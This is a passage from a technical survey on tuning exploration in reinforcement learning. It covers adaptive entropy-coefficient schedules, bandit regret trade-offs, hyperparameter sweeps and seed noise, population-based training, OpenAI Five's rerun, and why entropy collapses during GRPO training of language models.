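A suitable fraction of the maximum entropy depends on how many actions are worth trying, which differs between tasks and states. In a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, half the maximum entropy is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 316 tokens at every step, which would produce gibberish.

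### Raising the coefficient when the environment changes

A fixed target takes no account of changes in the task. If a robot's load becomes heavier halfway through training, its old policy may be wrong while its entropy remains exactly on target. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, propose adaptive entropy scheduling (AES), which sets the coefficient according to how fast the environment seems to be changing. Their analysis bounds the regret at each step by a constant plus

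C₁ × drift/α + C₂ × α.

Drift is the distance the best policy has moved since the previous step, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities. If the best probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the drift is 0.2. The first term is the cost of following the change too slowly, and the second is the cost of acting more randomly than necessary. Their sum is smallest at

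α = √(C₁ × drift/C₂),

so fourfold drift doubles the best coefficient. With both constants at 1 and a drift of 0.01, the best coefficient is 0.1 and the cost is 0.2. If drift rises to 0.04, keeping the coefficient at 0.1 costs 0.5, while raising it to 0.2 costs 0.4. Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction thus adds only 25%.

An agent cannot observe drift directly because it doesn't know the best policy, so Wang and colleagues use prediction errors instead. Each error is the difference between the agent's value estimate before an action and the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. AES takes the 0.9 quantile of the absolute errors in the current training batch, which is the level that the largest tenth exceed. It smooths this number by adding 5% of the new value to 95% of the previous smoothed value. The coefficient is the square root of the average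 smoothed value over the run so far, with a minimum of 0.0001 and a maximum of 1 (0.1 for PPO).

Prediction errors rise when the environment changes, because old estimates become wrong. But they are also large early in training and whenever rewards are noisy, even if the environment hasn't changed. They also depend on the reward scale. If all rewards become 100 times larger, so do the errors, but their square root grows only tenfold. The coefficient would need to grow by a factor of 100 to keep the same behaviour, so AES brings back some of the scale dependence that SAC's rule removes.

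Averaging over the whole run also slows the response. Suppose the signal has averaged 1 for a million updates and then quadruples. According to the cost formula, the coefficient should double, but after 10,000 more updates the average has reached only 1.03 and the coefficient has risen by about 1.5%.

### Does the theorem cover the schedule?

The theorem concerns a simplified learner that observes the loss of every action at each step, so it does not need to explore. It updates its probabilities with a learning rate η. When η is small, the learner follows a moving optimum slowly, which adds extra loss proportional to drift/η. Wang and colleagues set η proportional to α, so the formula divides the drift by α.

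If the engineer could choose η and α separately, the same bound would be lowest with no entropy term. The mathematics therefore supports faster learning under drift, but does not by itself show that more randomness helps. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the underlying algorithms' learning rates fixed and changed only the entropy coefficient. They nevertheless list "coupling" as a component of AES in their ablation, and do not explain what they changed in the variant without it. That variant scored 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the full method.

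The proof also requires that the learning rate never falls. It discards a term that is zero or negative under this condition but positive when the rate falls. The schedule can violate this condition because the learning rate is tied to the coefficient, which falls whenever the average signal falls.

The appendix gives two remedies: dividing the run into blocks, or keeping the learning rate at its highest value so far. The second would also keep the coefficient from falling, so the agent could not become less random in quiet periods, which is half the purpose of the method. Neither the proof for the online schedule nor the schedule used in the experiments applies either remedy, so the gap remains. A corrected proof might bound the missing term using the coefficient's lower limit, but with a limit of 0.0001 that bound could be very large.

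Another condition is that the signal must never understate the drift. Wang and colleagues describe how to calibrate prediction errors on benchmarks with known drift, so that the condition holds with a chosen probability for new cases of the same kind. That probability is not assured for unfamiliar kinds of change. They present their reinforcement learning result as a description of the problem's structure, with separate terms for learning errors, rather than as a complete guarantee for neural networks.

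### The test on 12 tasks

The case for AES therefore rests mainly on its experiments. Wang and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks: one simple navigation task, five robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator and six in Isaac Gym. They added it to SAC, PPO, soft Q-learning and MEow, a newer maximum-entropy method. Each task had a steady version and four versions with abrupt, linear, periodic or mixed changes. In MuJoCo, for example, an abrupt change multiplied body mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Without AES, SAC adjusted its coefficient automatically using the customary entropy target, while the other three algorithms used fixed coefficients.

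After abrupt changes, the average time SAC took to regain its earlier performance across the 12 tasks fell from 13.96% to 7.74% of the training steps. In a run of 10 million steps, that is a drop from about 1.4 million steps to 0.77 million. PPO's average recovery time fell from 12.12% to 8.43%. Recovery was faster in all 48 combinations of task and algorithm. Each result is an average over five random seeds, but the tables give no confidence intervals.

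Recovery time alone doesn't show that AES tracks drift, because an agent that simply learns faster would also recover faster. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the curve of reward against training steps, which rises if an agent learns faster or reaches a higher level. Even on steady tasks, where there is no drift to track, AES raised this measure for SAC by 13% on the navigation task, 24% on MuJoCo and 13% on Isaac Gym.

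Dividing the improvement under each kind of change by the improvement on steady tasks gives a rough estimate of the part specific to drift. For SAC:

| Kind of change | MuJoCo: total gain | MuJoCo: gain beyond steady | Isaac Gym: total gain | Isaac Gym: gain beyond steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 30% | 5% | 26% | 11% |
| Linear | 24% | none | 35% | 19% |
| Periodic | 38% | 11% | 67% | 47% |
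| Mixed | 45% | 17% | 55% | 37% |

Most of the gain on MuJoCo would therefore appear even without drift. AES may just set a better coefficient for these tasks than SAC's rule does. On Isaac Gym, more of the gain is specific to changing conditions, especially periodic ones. PPO on MuJoCo scored higher overall with AES, but it lost 27% of its steady performance to abrupt changes, compared with 25% without AES.

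The ablation included a simpler rule that uses the same prediction errors but raises the coefficient linearly. It scored 0.76, while a fixed coefficient scored 0.78, so using the prediction errors is not enough by itself to beat a fixed coefficient. A more informative comparison would give the agent a constant coefficient equal to the average that AES used on the same task. If the constant did as well as AES, the benefit would come from the level of the coefficient rather than its changes over time.

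### Slower cooling when rewards vary

*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) starts from a different problem. Whenever the coefficient changes, the policy performs below its potential until it adapts. A similar loss occurs when a physical system is heated, cooled or compressed at finite speed. To a first approximation, that loss equals friction times the square of the speed of change, added up over the whole process. It is smallest when the system changes slowly where friction is high.

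For the entropy coefficient, friction is the sum of the reward's covariances with itself at successive time steps. If the deviations from the average reward have a variance of 1 and are independent, friction is 1. If each deviation instead carries over to the next step with a correlation of 0.9, friction is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The method, called MEW for "minimum excess work", increases 1/α at each step by

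speed/√friction.

Quadrupling the friction therefore halves the speed of cooling. With constant friction, 1/α grows linearly and the coefficient eventually falls as 1/t, like the implicit schedule of natural policy gradient. The published pseudocode differs from this rule because it also multiplies each increase in 1/α by α. With constant friction, following the pseudocode would make the coefficient fall only as 1/√t, which is much slower late in training.

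Adamczyk and colleagues tested MEW on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, with a version of SAC that maximises average reward per step. Over five runs, MEW outperformed SAC's automatic rule. The automatic rule lowered the coefficient quickly, which made the policy almost deterministic, and later raised it again. A feedback rule behaves this way if it changes the coefficient faster than the policy can respond. MEW's coefficient fell steadily and varied less between runs.

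The evidence comes from one task, and Adamczyk and colleagues chose the starting coefficient of 0.2 as the best of five values. They also found similar performance for cooling speeds from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. This makes the speed easy to choose but raises the question of how much the exact schedule matters. If friction were 1, the rule in the text would lower the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.196 over a million steps at the slowest speed, and to below 0.01 at the fastest.

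When the environment changes late in training, AES gradually raises the coefficient if prediction errors grow. MEW can only lower the coefficient more slowly, so one that has already reached 0.01 stays at or below that level. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that raising the coefficient again may sometimes be useful and leave this to future work.

### The cost of not knowing the problem

A feedback rule still needs a target or a formula for the coefficient, a signal to measure, and a gain that sets how strongly the coefficient responds. In the two-action example, the gain is the step size, and 0.1 worked well for rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With rewards of 10 and 9, the coefficient reaches only 0.17 after three updates, far below its final value of 0.72. With rewards of 0.10 and 0.09, the same step size is so large that the coefficient keeps swinging between about 0.0006 and 0.05. Updating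 the logarithm of the coefficient solves this problem, because each update then changes the coefficient by a percentage. The engineer must still match the speed of the rule to the speed at which the policy learns.

Another rule could choose the gain or the target, but bandit theory shows that such adaptation can reduce reward. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) explains that in supervised learning, an engineer can compare models on stored data before using any of them, whereas a bandit learner has to find out which model suits the problem while making irreversible decisions. The learner loses reward in the process.

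Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, calculate how much regret a learner adds by not knowing in advance how many times the best option will change. Let K be the number of options, T the number of rounds and S the number of changes. A learner that knows S can keep its regret to about √(SKT). Marinov and Zimmert prove that if a learner doesn't know S and guarantees regret of at most C√(KT) when there is one change, then for larger S its regret is at least about (S/C)√(KT) on some problems.

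With four options and a million rounds, √(KT) is 2,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Learner | 1 change | 100 changes | 400 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the number of changes | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Doesn't know it, C = 1 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Doesn't know it, C = 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

A learner that is as good as possible for one change may lose ten times as much as necessary when there are 100. Choosing C = 10 removes that penalty but makes the guarantee for one change ten times worse, and the engineer has to choose C in advance. Better detection of changes would not remove the trade-off, which holds even if the learner always knows how many changes have occurred so far.

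The bound applies when the environment can react to the learner's actions, as an opponent in a game might. For changes that come from random processes and do not depend on the learner's actions, Marinov and Zimmert list methods that achieve about √(SKT) without knowing S. The changes in the AES experiments occurred at preset points in training, so the bound does not rule out near-perfect adaptation there.

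Not knowing which kind of policy a task requires can reduce a learner's reward even when no opponent reacts to its choices. Marinov and Zimmert prove a similar trade-off for a learner that must choose between a small set of simple policies and a larger set that contains them, including when the data come from a fixed random process. These theorems are about bandits and do not predict how much reward SAC or AES would lose. They do show that no rule can match, on every problem, a learner that knew the right level of complexity from the start.

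## How settings are tuned and how much the results depend on them

The formulas for good exploration settings contain quantities that an engineer rarely knows before training, such as the action gap or how fast the task changes. In practice, engineers try several values and keep the one that works best. Whether they can rely on that value depends on how they tested it and how much performance varies between settings, random seeds and tasks.

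### The ordinary procedure

To choose an entropy coefficient, an engineer picks several values to try, usually spaced by equal ratios, such as 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The engineer trains an agent with each value and repeats each run with several random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights, the agent's random choices and the chance events in the environment. These trial runs, together called a sweep, are often shorter than the final run to save computing. The engineer then picks the value with the best average score and trains with it again on new seeds to get a fair estimate of its performance.

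A sensitivity curve plots average score against the value of a setting. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), choosing a value for deployment will not be hard if the curve is fairly flat over a wide range, but it might be if scores differ greatly within a narrow one. If the best score is at the end of the tested range, a value outside that range may score even higher.

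Tuning several settings together makes the sweep much larger. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted the settings of well-known algorithms, leaving out those that describe the network's architecture. DQN has 16, Rainbow has 25 and DreamerV3 has 41. Trying five values for each of DQN's 16 settings would mean testing about 150 billion combinations. Engineers therefore tune a few settings and leave the rest at their defaults. In the count for SAC, the feedback rule that adjusts the entropy coefficient automatically adds two more settings, the target entropy and the step size for changing the coefficient.

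Researchers often tune settings with few seeds and short trial runs. In *Yahtzee*, Pape (2026) trained agents to play the dice game. He searched for settings on runs of 250,000 games before a final run of a million, typically with one seed per configuration. At 250,000 games, the two best algorithms averaged 230.4 and 230.2 points. Only the first, an actor-critic method called A2C that Pape found easier to tune, was trained for a million games. It averaged 241.8 in that run, against 254.6 for perfect play. The 0.2-point difference between two single runs could not show which algorithm would do better over a million games.

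### Noise that looks like sensitivity

Scores differ between seeds even when nothing else changes. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and that the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of n runs then has a standard error of 20/√n, and the highest of 20 such averages lies about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

| Seeds per setting | Standard error | Apparent lead of the best setting over the average | Apparent gap between best and worst |
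|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 37 | 75 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 22 | 43 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12 | 24 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 7 | 14 |

With three seeds, an engineer would see a gap of 43 points and might conclude that the task is very sensitive to the setting, even though the setting makes no difference. The best-scoring setting owes part of its score to luck, and its average will typically drop by about 22 points if the engineer trains it again on new seeds. Publishing the score from the sweep would therefore typically overstate the result by about 22 points.

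Noise can also hide real differences. If one of the 20 settings is truly 15 points better than the others, it comes first in about a third of sweeps with three seeds per setting and about 98% of sweeps with 30. Running 30 seeds for every setting would take 600 runs. Running three seeds for each setting and then 30 new seeds for the five highest-scoring settings would take 210, but the truly best setting may not make the top five.

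Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. Suppose two methods are equally good, but a researcher tries 20 settings of the new one and five of the older one, with three seeds each. The best score will be about 22 points too high for the new method and about 13 points too high for the older one, so the new method will appear better by roughly 8 or 9 points.

Testing a setting on new seeds corrects for lucky runs but doesn't show whether the setting suits other tasks. The exploration bonuses that Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* worked on that game but gave no clear advantage on other hard games.

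### A study of 250,000 agents

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They built a single program with more than 50 design choices, from the network's width to the form of the entropy term. When they drew all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing, because one bad value could ruin a run. They therefore varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the others at standard values that performed competitively.

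Andrychowicz and colleagues ran each combination with three seeds and used the median as its score. To judge a particular value, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all combinations that contained it. This is roughly the best score an engineer could expect after fixing that value and trying 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group.

For regularisation, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew 4,000 combinations of settings per environment. About a third had no regulariser, a third had a penalty or bonus with a fixed weight, and a third had a constraint, such as a minimum entropy, with a feedback rule that adjusted the weight. They found no evidence that any of these helped significantly, except on HalfCheetah, where all the constraints helped and the entropy constraint helped most. Even there, the required level of entropy hardly mattered. They suspect that the benefit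 came from the high initial weight, before the feedback rule had time to adjust it.

The study offers two possible reasons for the weak effect of regularisation: PPO's limit on the size of each update may make a KL penalty redundant, and a carefully chosen initial policy may provide enough exploration by itself. In a separate experiment, performance was very sensitive to how widely the agent's actions varied at the start of training. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, an initial standard deviation of 0.5 worked best in every environment except Hopper, where a higher value worked better. Making the weights in the network's last layer smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. These choices determine how the agent explores before it has learned anything, but publications rarely mention them.

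The comparison between using a regulariser and using none is well supported, since about 2,700 combinations of settings per environment had one and about 1,300 did not. The evidence about particular entropy coefficients is much weaker, because each of the six values tested, from 0.00001 to 0.003, appeared in only about 44 combinations per environment. The 95th percentile for each value therefore depends on its best two or three combinations. The study gives good reason to doubt that an entropy term is always necessary, but little guidance on which coefficient to use when one is needed.

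### What one setting for all tasks costs

Researchers already knew that environments can need very different settings, and Adkins and colleagues cite *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), among other works, on this point. Their own contribution is a measure of how much performance an engineer loses by using the same settings everywhere. They first put scores from different environments on a common scale, with 0 at the 5th percentile of all results in an environment and 1 at the 95th. They then define sensitivity as

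average score with the best setting for each environment − average score with the best single setting.

Suppose there are two environments and three settings. Setting A scores 1.0 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, setting B scores 0.3 and 1.0, and setting C scores 0.80 and 0.75. Choosing the best setting for each environment separately gives an average of 1.0. The best single setting is C, with an average of 0.775, so the sensitivity is 0.225. If C scored 1.0 in both environments, the sensitivity would be zero, whatever A and B scored.

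Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and six variants that normalise some part of the learning problem. They tried five values for each of four settings: the entropy coefficient, the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, and λ, which controls how much the agent relies on observed rewards instead of its own value estimates. They ran all 625 combinations for each algorithm on five simulated bodies with 200 seeds each, which came to more than 4.3 million training runs of 3 million steps.

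The 200 seeds make selection noise a minor problem. For plain PPO on Walker2d, the best combination averaged 761 points, with a standard deviation of 92 between runs. If all 625 combinations were equally good, the best would appear about 20 points above the average by chance with 200 seeds, compared with about 165 points with three seeds.

These are the entropy coefficients in the best combination for each environment, for plain PPO and three ways of normalising the advantage:

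| Environment | Plain PPO | Normalised within each batch | Divided by the range of returns | The same, with a lower limit on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

For plain PPO, the best coefficients span a factor of 100, even though the five environments are fairly similar. With each of the three normalisations, they span a factor of ten, which is a single step of the sweep. This fits Hafner and colleagues' argument for normalisation in DreamerV3, whose method is in the last column. However, the smallest value tested, 0.001, was often the best, so the true optimum may be lower in some environments.

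Normalisation did not reduce the overall need for tuning. All three methods raised the score when settings were tuned separately for each environment, but they also raised sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues found that the best pair of settings to tune separately for plain PPO was λ and the entropy coefficient. With the two methods that divide by the range of returns, the critic's learning rate came first and the entropy coefficient was not among the best three. Under these methods, the entropy coefficient was less important to tune and the learning rates were more important.

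An engineer who must fix all settings in advance cares most about the score of the best single setting, which equals the separately tuned score minus the sensitivity. If a change raises the tuned score by 0.10, the best single setting's score rises by 0.06 when sensitivity rises by 0.04, but falls by 0.05 when sensitivity rises by 0.15. Normalising within each batch raised the tuned score by more than it raised sensitivity, so the best single setting scored higher. Dividing by the range of returns lowered the best single setting's score, with or without the lower limit. These results come from PPO on five simulated bodies, where reward is never as rare as in some of DreamerV3's tasks.

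The measure probably understates how much performance an engineer would lose on a new task, because Adkins and colleagues chose the best single setting after seeing results from all five environments. They repeated the calculation with each environment left out in turn, and the algorithms mostly kept their relative positions. But they did not report how well a setting chosen on four environments worked on the fifth, which is the situation an engineer faces when setting values in advance.

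Their averages also leave out some failures. They dropped a combination if more than 10% of its runs diverged, meaning that learning broke down numerically. Otherwise, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A combination that diverges in one run out of twelve can therefore get the same score as one that never diverges. This matters little for comparing algorithms, but it matters a great deal to someone who can run the training only once.

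The findings of the two large studies seem to conflict on entropy. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that an entropy term rarely helped, while Adkins and colleagues found its coefficient to be among the most useful settings to tune in plain PPO. One reason may be that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested no fixed coefficient above 0.003, whereas plain PPO's best coefficient was at least 0.01 in three of the five environments Adkins and colleagues used. The studies may also differ in reward scale, which changes the effect of a given coefficient. Adkins and colleagues did no runs without an entropy term, so their results cannot show whether plain PPO needed one. An entropy term would also have more effect if the initial policy were poorly chosen, but neither study varied the entropy term and the initial policy together.

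### Small tests of decay schedules

Neither large study tested epsilon schedules. Two recent small studies did, and they reached different conclusions.

In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) used CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They tried exponential schedules, in which epsilon is β^t at iteration t, and found β = 0.9999 best. With larger values the agent acted randomly for too long, and with smaller ones it got stuck in a poor solution. They also tried linear, logarithmic, inverse and oscillating schedules, and the inverse and oscillating ones did better. They concluded that the best schedule is "highly task-dependent".

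Testing one task cannot show how the best schedule differs between tasks. Perkins and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, though they note that results under every schedule were noisy and varied substantially from run to run. A run took about 20 seconds on average, so 30 seeds would have taken about ten minutes per schedule. They also suggest that a rapid decline in epsilon works better, but their own results don't fit this well. The logarithmic schedule did worse than the oscillating one, even though its epsilon was lower after 10,000 iterations (about 0.08, compared with an average of about 0.23).

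One of their results suggests a general problem with tuning settings one at a time. With ordinary replay, in which DQN trains on random samples of its past experience, the inverse schedule had the best average reward. When they switched to prioritised replay, which samples surprising experiences more often, the same schedule performed very badly. If this result holds with more seeds, a schedule tuned for one version of an algorithm can fail after a change that doesn't directly involve exploration.

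Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained DQN to divide transmission power among mobile users. With three users there are 64 possible actions, and with five there are 1,024. Epsilon fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.05 over 90% to 99% of the run, and they measured the average reward per episode over the last 30 episodes:

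| Share of the run over which epsilon falls | Three users | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 195.1 ± 19.1 | 303.5 ± 54.0 |
| 98% | 195.8 ± 18.3 | 278.3 ± 62.0 |
| 95% | 195.2 ± 19.6 | 287.3 ± 58.8 |
| 90% | 196.2 ± 18.5 | 293.6 ± 61.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across five seeds. A test for differences between the schedules gave p = 0.96 for three users and p = 0.002 for five users. Iradukunda and colleagues infer that the schedule matters, and that longer exploration helps, when the number of actions is large relative to the training budget.

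The second p-value is hard to reconcile with the table. With a standard deviation of about 59 and five seeds, four equally good schedules would typically show a gap of about 54 points between the highest and lowest average, but the gap in the table is only 25. The test probably treated each of the last 30 episodes as a separate observation, which gives 150 per schedule. Episodes from the same run share one trained network, so they provide much less evidence than 150 independent runs would. If so, the test may have detected differences between individual runs rather than between schedules. The order of the averages doesn't support longer exploration either, because the slowest schedule did best and the second slowest did worst.

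The four schedules are also nearly the same. Over a run of 50,000 steps, the slowest produces about 26,000 random choices and the fastest about 23,900. The comparison left out the schedule used in the study's main experiments, which finishes its decline halfway through the run and produces about 14,400. The choice of algorithm had a far larger effect. With five users, ordinary DQN transmitted slightly less data than a policy that chose power levels at random, while a simpler network that predicts only the immediate reward transmitted 83% more than DQN. The agent's choices do not affect the next state in this problem, so the simpler network suits it, but the results are weak evidence about tasks in which exploration has to reach distant states.

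Pape's Yahtzee experiments varied the entropy coefficient instead of epsilon. He compared runs with no entropy term, a standard schedule, a weaker schedule and a stronger one. The standard schedule used separate coefficients for re-rolling dice and for choosing a scoring category, because the re-rolling decisions tended to collapse early. It held both coefficients constant for the first part of training and then lowered them. Pape reports that only a narrow range of settings avoids both a policy that collapses and one too random to learn important strategies. But the weaker and stronger schedules changed both coefficients and their timing together, and most configurations in the study had one seed, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered or how narrow the range is.

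These small studies are useful for seeing how a particular program behaves and for deciding what to test next. An engineer cannot use them to set a schedule for a different task, and because they use so few seeds, they are weak evidence even about the tasks they tested.

### Population-based training

A sweep usually looks for one value or schedule to use throughout a run. Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes settings while the agents train. With 20 agents, it could work as follows:

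1. Each agent starts with its own randomly chosen entropy coefficient and learning rate.
2. All agents train for a fixed interval, such as a million steps, and the program then compares their scores.
3. Each of the four worst agents discards its network and copies the network and settings of one of the four best.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, so that the copy tries something slightly different.
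5. Training continues, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4 after every interval.

The settings used along the final network's line of copies form a schedule that nobody had to choose beforehand. For example, if an entropy coefficient started at 0.01 and was multiplied by 0.8 at each of ten successive copies, it would end at about 0.001. The 20 agents together use about as much computing as a sweep of 20 settings with one seed each, but the badly performing runs don't continue to the end.

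The method is a feedback rule, and its designer must still choose the population size, the interval, the share of agents to replace and the size of the changes. Adkins and colleagues call such numbers "hyper-hyperparameters" and propose measuring whether automatic tuning methods make an algorithm less sensitive to its settings when these numbers are counted among them.

Exploration is particularly difficult to tune this way because its drawbacks appear before its benefits. An agent that stops taking random actions often scores higher at once, while an agent that keeps exploring may need ten million more steps to discover a better strategy. If the program compares scores every million steps, it will tend to replace the second agent before the discovery. Testing both agents without random actions removes part of this bias. Longer intervals between comparisons remove more of it, but they also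 make the settings change less often.

Unlike in a sweep, when one agent happens to find a good strategy early, the others can copy its network and the strategy with it, whether or not the agent's settings contributed to the discovery. This helps someone who wants one good agent, but it makes the resulting schedule hard to interpret, since the settings may have spread only because they belonged to a network that succeeded by chance.

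### OpenAI Five and its rerun

People can also adjust settings by hand during a run. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. The run was too large for the developers to test each setting in a separate experiment, so they tried changes on the main run, kept those that seemed to work and reversed others. During the ten months of training, they also changed the network and adapted the system to new versions of the game.

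Afterwards, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game with the final network. The developers used a simpler schedule based on what they had learned, and changed only four settings during training: the entropy coefficient, the learning rate, the extent to which the five characters shared rewards, and how far ahead the agent looked when it judged its actions. Training Rerun took about two months and roughly a fifth of the original computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original agent.

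This shows that the game did not require months of improvised changes. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the schedule, because Rerun also avoided the changes of network and game version that had interrupted the first run. OpenAI trained only one such agent, so how often the same schedule would succeed is also unknown.

### What a schedule found afterwards proves

Rerun is evidence that a good simple schedule existed for Dota 2, but an engineer who sets a schedule before the first run on a new task needs a way to find one without having trained on that task. Rerun's developers had ten months of experience with the same game. In bandit problems, too, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues needed the action gap and the length of the run to write down a temperature schedule that works.

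Two experiments would help separate these questions. In the first, researchers would record the schedule from a successful run and use it, unchanged, to train new agents on the same task with perhaps 30 new seeds. If nearly all of them succeed, the task didn't require adjustments during the run, and a preset schedule is good enough once someone has found it. If many fail, the schedule may have depended on events in the original run, such as when the agent first discovered a useful strategy. The schedule would then lower the entropy coefficient too early for an agent that made the same discovery two million steps later.

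The second experiment would test the recorded schedule on tasks that were not used to find it, and compare it with a schedule tuned for each of those tasks. A small difference would justify setting the schedule in advance, at least for tasks of the same kind. The comparison needs many tasks as well as many seeds, because 30 runs on one new task show only how well the schedule transfers to that task.

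## Why entropy falls when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Many language-model runs have no exploration setting like the epsilon schedule or bonus weight that an engineer must choose before training an Atari agent. The model explores only because it samples its answers from its own probabilities, and without countermeasures most of the variety in those answers usually disappears early in training.

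### One update on one question

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one maths question, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the question, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
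4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the decisive step.

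GRPO also uses PPO's limit on the size of an update. With the usual limit of 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value at the time of sampling, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times that value. The limit only takes effect when several updates use the same batch of answers.

Epsilon-greedy exploration would work badly for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an epsilon of 0.01 would put about ten random tokens into an answer of 1,000 tokens. Sampling from the model's own probabilities keeps the text coherent, but it rarely produces anything to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model uses a method once in 1,000 attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight answers will include it, and training can reward the method only in those groups.

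### How likely answers become likelier

Consider a point in an answer where the model chooses among three tokens, X, Y and Z, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.802 nats. Suppose X always leads to a correct answer and the other two never do. The average reward is 0.7, so X has an advantage of 0.3, and Y and Z have −0.7 each. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

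The model computes the three probabilities from a score for each token. On average, a policy-gradient step changes the score of token a by

η × p(a) × A(a),

where η is the step size, p(a) the token's probability and A(a) its advantage. The factor p(a) appears because the model samples likely tokens more often, so training adjusts them more often. With η = 1, the scores change by 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The new probabilities are 0.764, 0.154 and 0.082, and entropy falls to 0.700.

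Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general formula for small steps:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln p(a), p(a) × A(a)).

The covariance is positive when the tokens that the model already favours are also the ones whose scores rise most. For the three tokens, the formula gives:

| Token that leads to a correct answer | Covariance | Entropy after one step (0.802 before) |
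|---|---|---|
| X (probability 0.7) | 0.099 | 0.700 |
| Y (probability 0.2) | −0.066 | 0.864 |
| Z (probability 0.1) | −0.032 | 0.834 |

Entropy rises temporarily when training reinforces an unlikely but correct token. If that token is the only correct choice, training eventually moves almost all the probability to it, and entropy falls to near zero.

Training can reduce variety even among choices that earn the same reward. Suppose X and Y both always lead to a correct answer and only Z fails. X and Y have the same advantage, but the model samples X more often, so X's score rises more. After one step, X is 3.68 times as likely as Y, up from 3.5 times, and entropy has fallen to 0.770. If X and Y begin different solution methods, the model is gradually losing a method that works. Natural policy gradient, which removes the factor p(a), would leave the ratio at 3.5.

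Whether entropy falls in a real run therefore depends on whether correct answers tend to be the likely ones. Cui and colleagues measured this tendency as a covariance while training the model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each complete answer as a single action. The covariance was large at first, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive as it shrank. It was higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

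A later study, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), compared the covariance approximation with the measured change in entropy between successive saved versions of a model. The approximation gave the right direction in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The 44 cases come from 11 runs that did not fail, so they provide little evidence about the most unstable training.

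### Rewarded and penalised answers

The covariance formula averages over all the tokens that the model might have chosen. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the effect of the token that it did choose. They give each token a score S = p(H + ln p), where H is the entropy at that point. The change in entropy is then about

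−α × (S of the chosen token − average S),

where α is the learning rate times the advantage, and the average uses the model's own probabilities. In the three-token example, rewarding X lowers entropy by 0.141α, while rewarding Y raises it by 0.332α and rewarding Z by 0.321α. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

If every choice had the same advantage, these effects would cancel on average, because the model picks X much more often than Y or Z. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the model learns from answers it has just sampled. Random sampling therefore doesn't lower entropy by itself, at least for small steps. Entropy falls because likely tokens have higher advantages.

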